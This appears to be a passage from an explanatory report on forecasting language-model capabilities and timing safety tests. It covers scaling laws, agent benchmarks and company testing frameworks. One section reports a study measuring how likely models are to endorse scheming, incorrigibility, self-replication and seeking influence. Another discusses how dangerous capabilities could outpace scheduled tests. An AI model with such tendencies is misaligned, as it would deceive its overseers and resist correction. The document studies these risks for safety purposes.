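Developers sometimes change the length of a run during training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 began on a schedule for 5 trillion tokens, but its developers stretched the second half so that the run would cover the whole dataset of 5.93 trillion tokens once. At the training speed they report, the extension took about 34,000 processor-hours and cost about $67,000. They stopped the 32-billion-parameter run early, at 5.5 trillion tokens, which saved about $120,000. By the loss law's estimate, stopping early raised the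 loss by only about 0.001, so the saving almost certainly justified the small drop in average performance.

The same team also extended a run because the results were still improving. After releasing OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors, at a cost of roughly $226,000 at the same hourly price. This produced a stronger model, OLMo 3.1. Deciding to extend a run is much easier when the score is rising, as it was here, than when it is still at chance.

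## What uncertain onset means for capability forecasts and safety testing

A laboratory that misjudges when its model will learn arithmetic wastes money. If a capability could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, the laboratory also needs to predict it early enough to prepare safeguards. The track record of published forecasts gives some idea of how much warning it can expect.

### The forecasts for GPT-4

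OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts from much smaller models trained in the same way. Shortly after the run began, the company extrapolated GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the forecast was very accurate. Before training ended, it also registered forecasts for HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. These used the law

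−average of log(pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The law applies only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, so the forecasts covered skills that the small models already had to some degree. The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine the score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 30%, but the first pair's average pass rate is 50% and the second's is 30%.

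The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. Larger models had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Forecasts from public models

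A single model family often has only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep rise. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public base models from 21 families instead. The difficulty is that the same compute buys more ability in some families than in others. Their solution was to describe each model by its scores on eight standard benchmarks, condensed into three weighted averages that account for about 97% of the variation between models. The first average, a measure of general ability, accounts for nearly 80% by itself. If S stands for these three numbers, the method assumes that

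S = θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β · S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while β and α are the same for all families. In the fits, a tenfold increase in compute raised general ability by 0.52 units in the Llama 2 family and by 0.17 in Pythia. Pythia would need about a thousandfold increase to match Llama 2's gain from a tenfold one.

Ruan's team tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted the law to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. The table shows typical errors, calculated from their mean squared errors.

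| Task | Typical error, from compute | Typical error, from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points |
| Persian question answering | 14 points | 6 points |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points |

With so many models, the jumps became smooth but steep curves. Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. On AgentBench, a set of tasks that require a model to act over many steps, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models with a typical error of 1.5 points.

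These results are impressive, but they don't show that a laboratory can forecast a model's multiplication score before training it. The forecaster needs the model's scores on the other benchmarks, so the model must already exist. For a planned model, the forecaster would have to extrapolate those scores first, which adds another error. Some of the weaker models in the fit also scored slightly above chance. The method is most useful for a finished model that nobody has yet tested on some expensive task.

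In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score a developer can reach after post-training, given the model's pre-training compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute to the 98th percentile of scores, which only 2% of models with the same compute exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimates are as follows.

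| Benchmark | Attainable accuracy |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 42% |

To test whether such estimates hold over time, Zhang's team fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is looser than it sounds, because at 96% twice as many models as intended would be above the curve. Each period also lasted only a few months. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed limit that ignored compute.

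Attainable scores in mathematics were clearly unstable over time. In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, in early 2026. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the compute-based estimate for mathematics at that level was only 54%. The two fits use different data and are not strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on the 54% would probably have been far too pessimistic. A check on a newer mathematics competition found no clear sign that leaked test questions had inflated the scores, though it could not rule out a small effect.

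### What a pre-training forecast leaves out

In 2023, a forecast of the base model's abilities covered most of what the released model could do. OpenAI found that, on average, GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. This is still roughly true of knowledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, base models are close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and following instructions.

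Reinforcement learning accounts for part of the difference, and two checkpoints with the same base score can respond to it very differently. Tools add more, because a model that can run its own code can find and fix mistakes. So does test-time computation, the extra work a model does when answering, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning or making several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts and a program can check the solutions, ten attempts raise the success rate to about 65% without changing the model.

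In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, which here were a command line, Python and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software bugs. With the best public scaffold, the same model solved 62.2%. A forecast of SWE-bench scores must therefore specify how much effort goes into elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a given model.

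In February 2025, Pimpale's team made one forecast for each level of effort. They took chat ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers, and fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings by release date. They then fitted a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores from ratings. In tests on past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 11.9 for predicting scores directly from training compute. Release date probably worked better because it also reflects improvements in data and methods.

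| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the higher forecast for January and 27 above the lower one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts might be too low, because their method did not account for new reasoning models, which use much more computation per answer. The higher forecast was instead slightly too high, possibly because their sigmoid rises to 100%, which is too high a limit if some of the problems are faulty.

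An error of 6 points over 11 months is good, but SWE-bench scores were already well above zero and rising when the team made the forecast. The team was much less certain about dates. They expected the best AI systems to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for a company to plan its safeguards around.

### Risk-related answers during pre-training

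Few studies have measured how dangerous tendencies change with scale in models trained under controlled conditions. For *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs, 85 on each of three text collections. They used 154 sets of questions about risky behaviour, which an earlier project had generated with a language model. For each set, they measured the average probability that a model gave to the answers matching the risky behaviour, then sorted the sets into five groups.

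Statements in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more probable as compute increased. The probability of the other two groups, scheming and incorrigibility (resistance to correction by people), stayed flat or fell. The table gives the change in probability for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 points | −0.03 points |
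| DCLM (filtered web pages) | −0.06 points | −0.29 points |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic text) | +0.02 points | −0.39 points |

The split appears in three quite different collections, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the data. It is mildly reassuring about what pre-training alone produces. But agreeing with a statement about self-replication is very different from being able to copy oneself to another computer, which these models are far too weak to do. The changes are also tiny. If the steepest decline continued from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOPs, it would lower the probability by only another 2.3 points. These measurements would not reveal a tendency that appears only in larger models or after reinforcement learning.

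### When companies have to test

The first company frameworks set testing intervals in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in data and methods. Later frameworks leave more of the timing to the company.

| Text | When tests or reports are due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months |
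| OpenAI, December 2023 | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, including during training |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before it deploys a frontier model, and before some internal uses of agents |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Lighter tests at points the company chooses, by time, compute or stage of development; a full assessment before release |
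| Anthropic, February 2026 | A public risk report every three to six months |

The EU Code's safety chapter concerns models with systemic risk, a category that EU law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's risk reports cover all its public models and any internal models that it thinks could pose significant additional risks.

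Anthropic's experience shows that a fixed testing schedule is hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their methods for eliciting the model's capabilities. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. A laboratory with limited staff therefore has to trade frequency against thoroughness, and frequent tests that underestimate a model can make it seem safer than it is.

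The early policy also required a safety buffer, meaning that a model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous capability. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish this. Anthropic explained that current techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so the company had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

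### How far a capability can move between two tests

A calculation shows why the buffer is hard to predict. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a dangerous task, and its success rate follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of effective compute. Steepness is the increase in the log-odds of success for each tenfold increase in effective compute. The middle columns show the success rate at the next test.

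| Steepness | After 2 times the compute | After 4 times | After 6 times | Increase needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 390-fold |
| 5 | 8% | 29% | 50% | 6-fold |
| 10 | 29% | 89% | 98% | 2.5-fold |

If the danger line is success in half of all attempts, a result of 2% leaves a sixfold buffer on the middle curve. On the steepest curve, a test after every fourfold increase would go from 2% to 89% with no result in between. Testers can't tell from one low score which curve the model is on, and they may see no successes at all, because a model with a 2% success rate has a 13% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test.

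If tests are scheduled by the calendar, how much success rates rise between them depends partly on how fast compute grows. Pimpale's team cite an estimate that compute for large pre-training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, compute grows 1.6-fold in six months, which would raise success from 2% to 5% on the middle curve. Better elicitation could matter just as much. A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 33% to 62%, a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. The same gain would raise a 2% success rate to 6% with no further training, and to 16% when combined with six months of compute growth. An interval defined only by pre-training compute would miss the scaffold's contribution.

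### Whether tests would catch a step change

The case for relying on frequent tests is that most apparent jumps look gradual when measured suitably. Held and colleagues argue that much of the unpredictability in benchmark scores comes from how researchers ask and score the questions. On MMLU, they showed models the lettered options but compared the probabilities of each option's full text, including its letter. Compute then explained 61% of the variation in loss, compared with 28% in the usual lettered format, while the best accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. The observational laws support this view for several tasks where improvement once looked abrupt. Hinted tests, which give weak models part of a solution, can also reveal progress while ordinary scores are still near zero.

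More frequent tests would also reduce the risk from a steep curve. In the example above, testing after every 1.5-fold increase in compute would catch the steepest curve at a success rate of about 11%, early enough to respond. This works if the testers get close to the model's best performance and the rise is no steeper than they assumed.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major model's safety documents, doubts that the current approach will give enough warning. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams worked on difficult scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement. Anthropic concluded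 that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around these models' remaining weaknesses, and is not convinced that this method will catch the change in advance. Mowshowitz also asks what result would have crossed the threshold, since Anthropic had not made this clear. This criticism is fair, because an increase from 8.4 to 15 days is easy to call modest when nobody has named a number beforehand. Another increase by the same factor would bring the figure to 27 days.

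This objection holds even if every capability improves smoothly during training. If the model lacks only a better scaffold or a new way of dividing up the work, a user could supply it after release, when the model's parameters no longer change and no training milestone triggers a test. Soft metrics also help less here than on school arithmetic, because for a new weapon there may be no correct solution to compare against, or none that a company would want to write down. Internal precursors can't yet make up for this, because researchers have not identified any for capabilities of this kind.

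Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". In February, the company had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Frequent tests with soft metrics protect well against a gradual rise that a company has thought to measure. They protect less well against a change in how people use a model, and nobody has shown that they would catch a steep rise in performance on a task with no known solutions. A company can partly compensate by leaving more time between training a model and using it. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, which matters because a model can do harm inside a company before its public release. *Anthropic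 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Such a delay gives testers time to try better scaffolds and longer attempts on the finished model, even if nobody predicted the onset.
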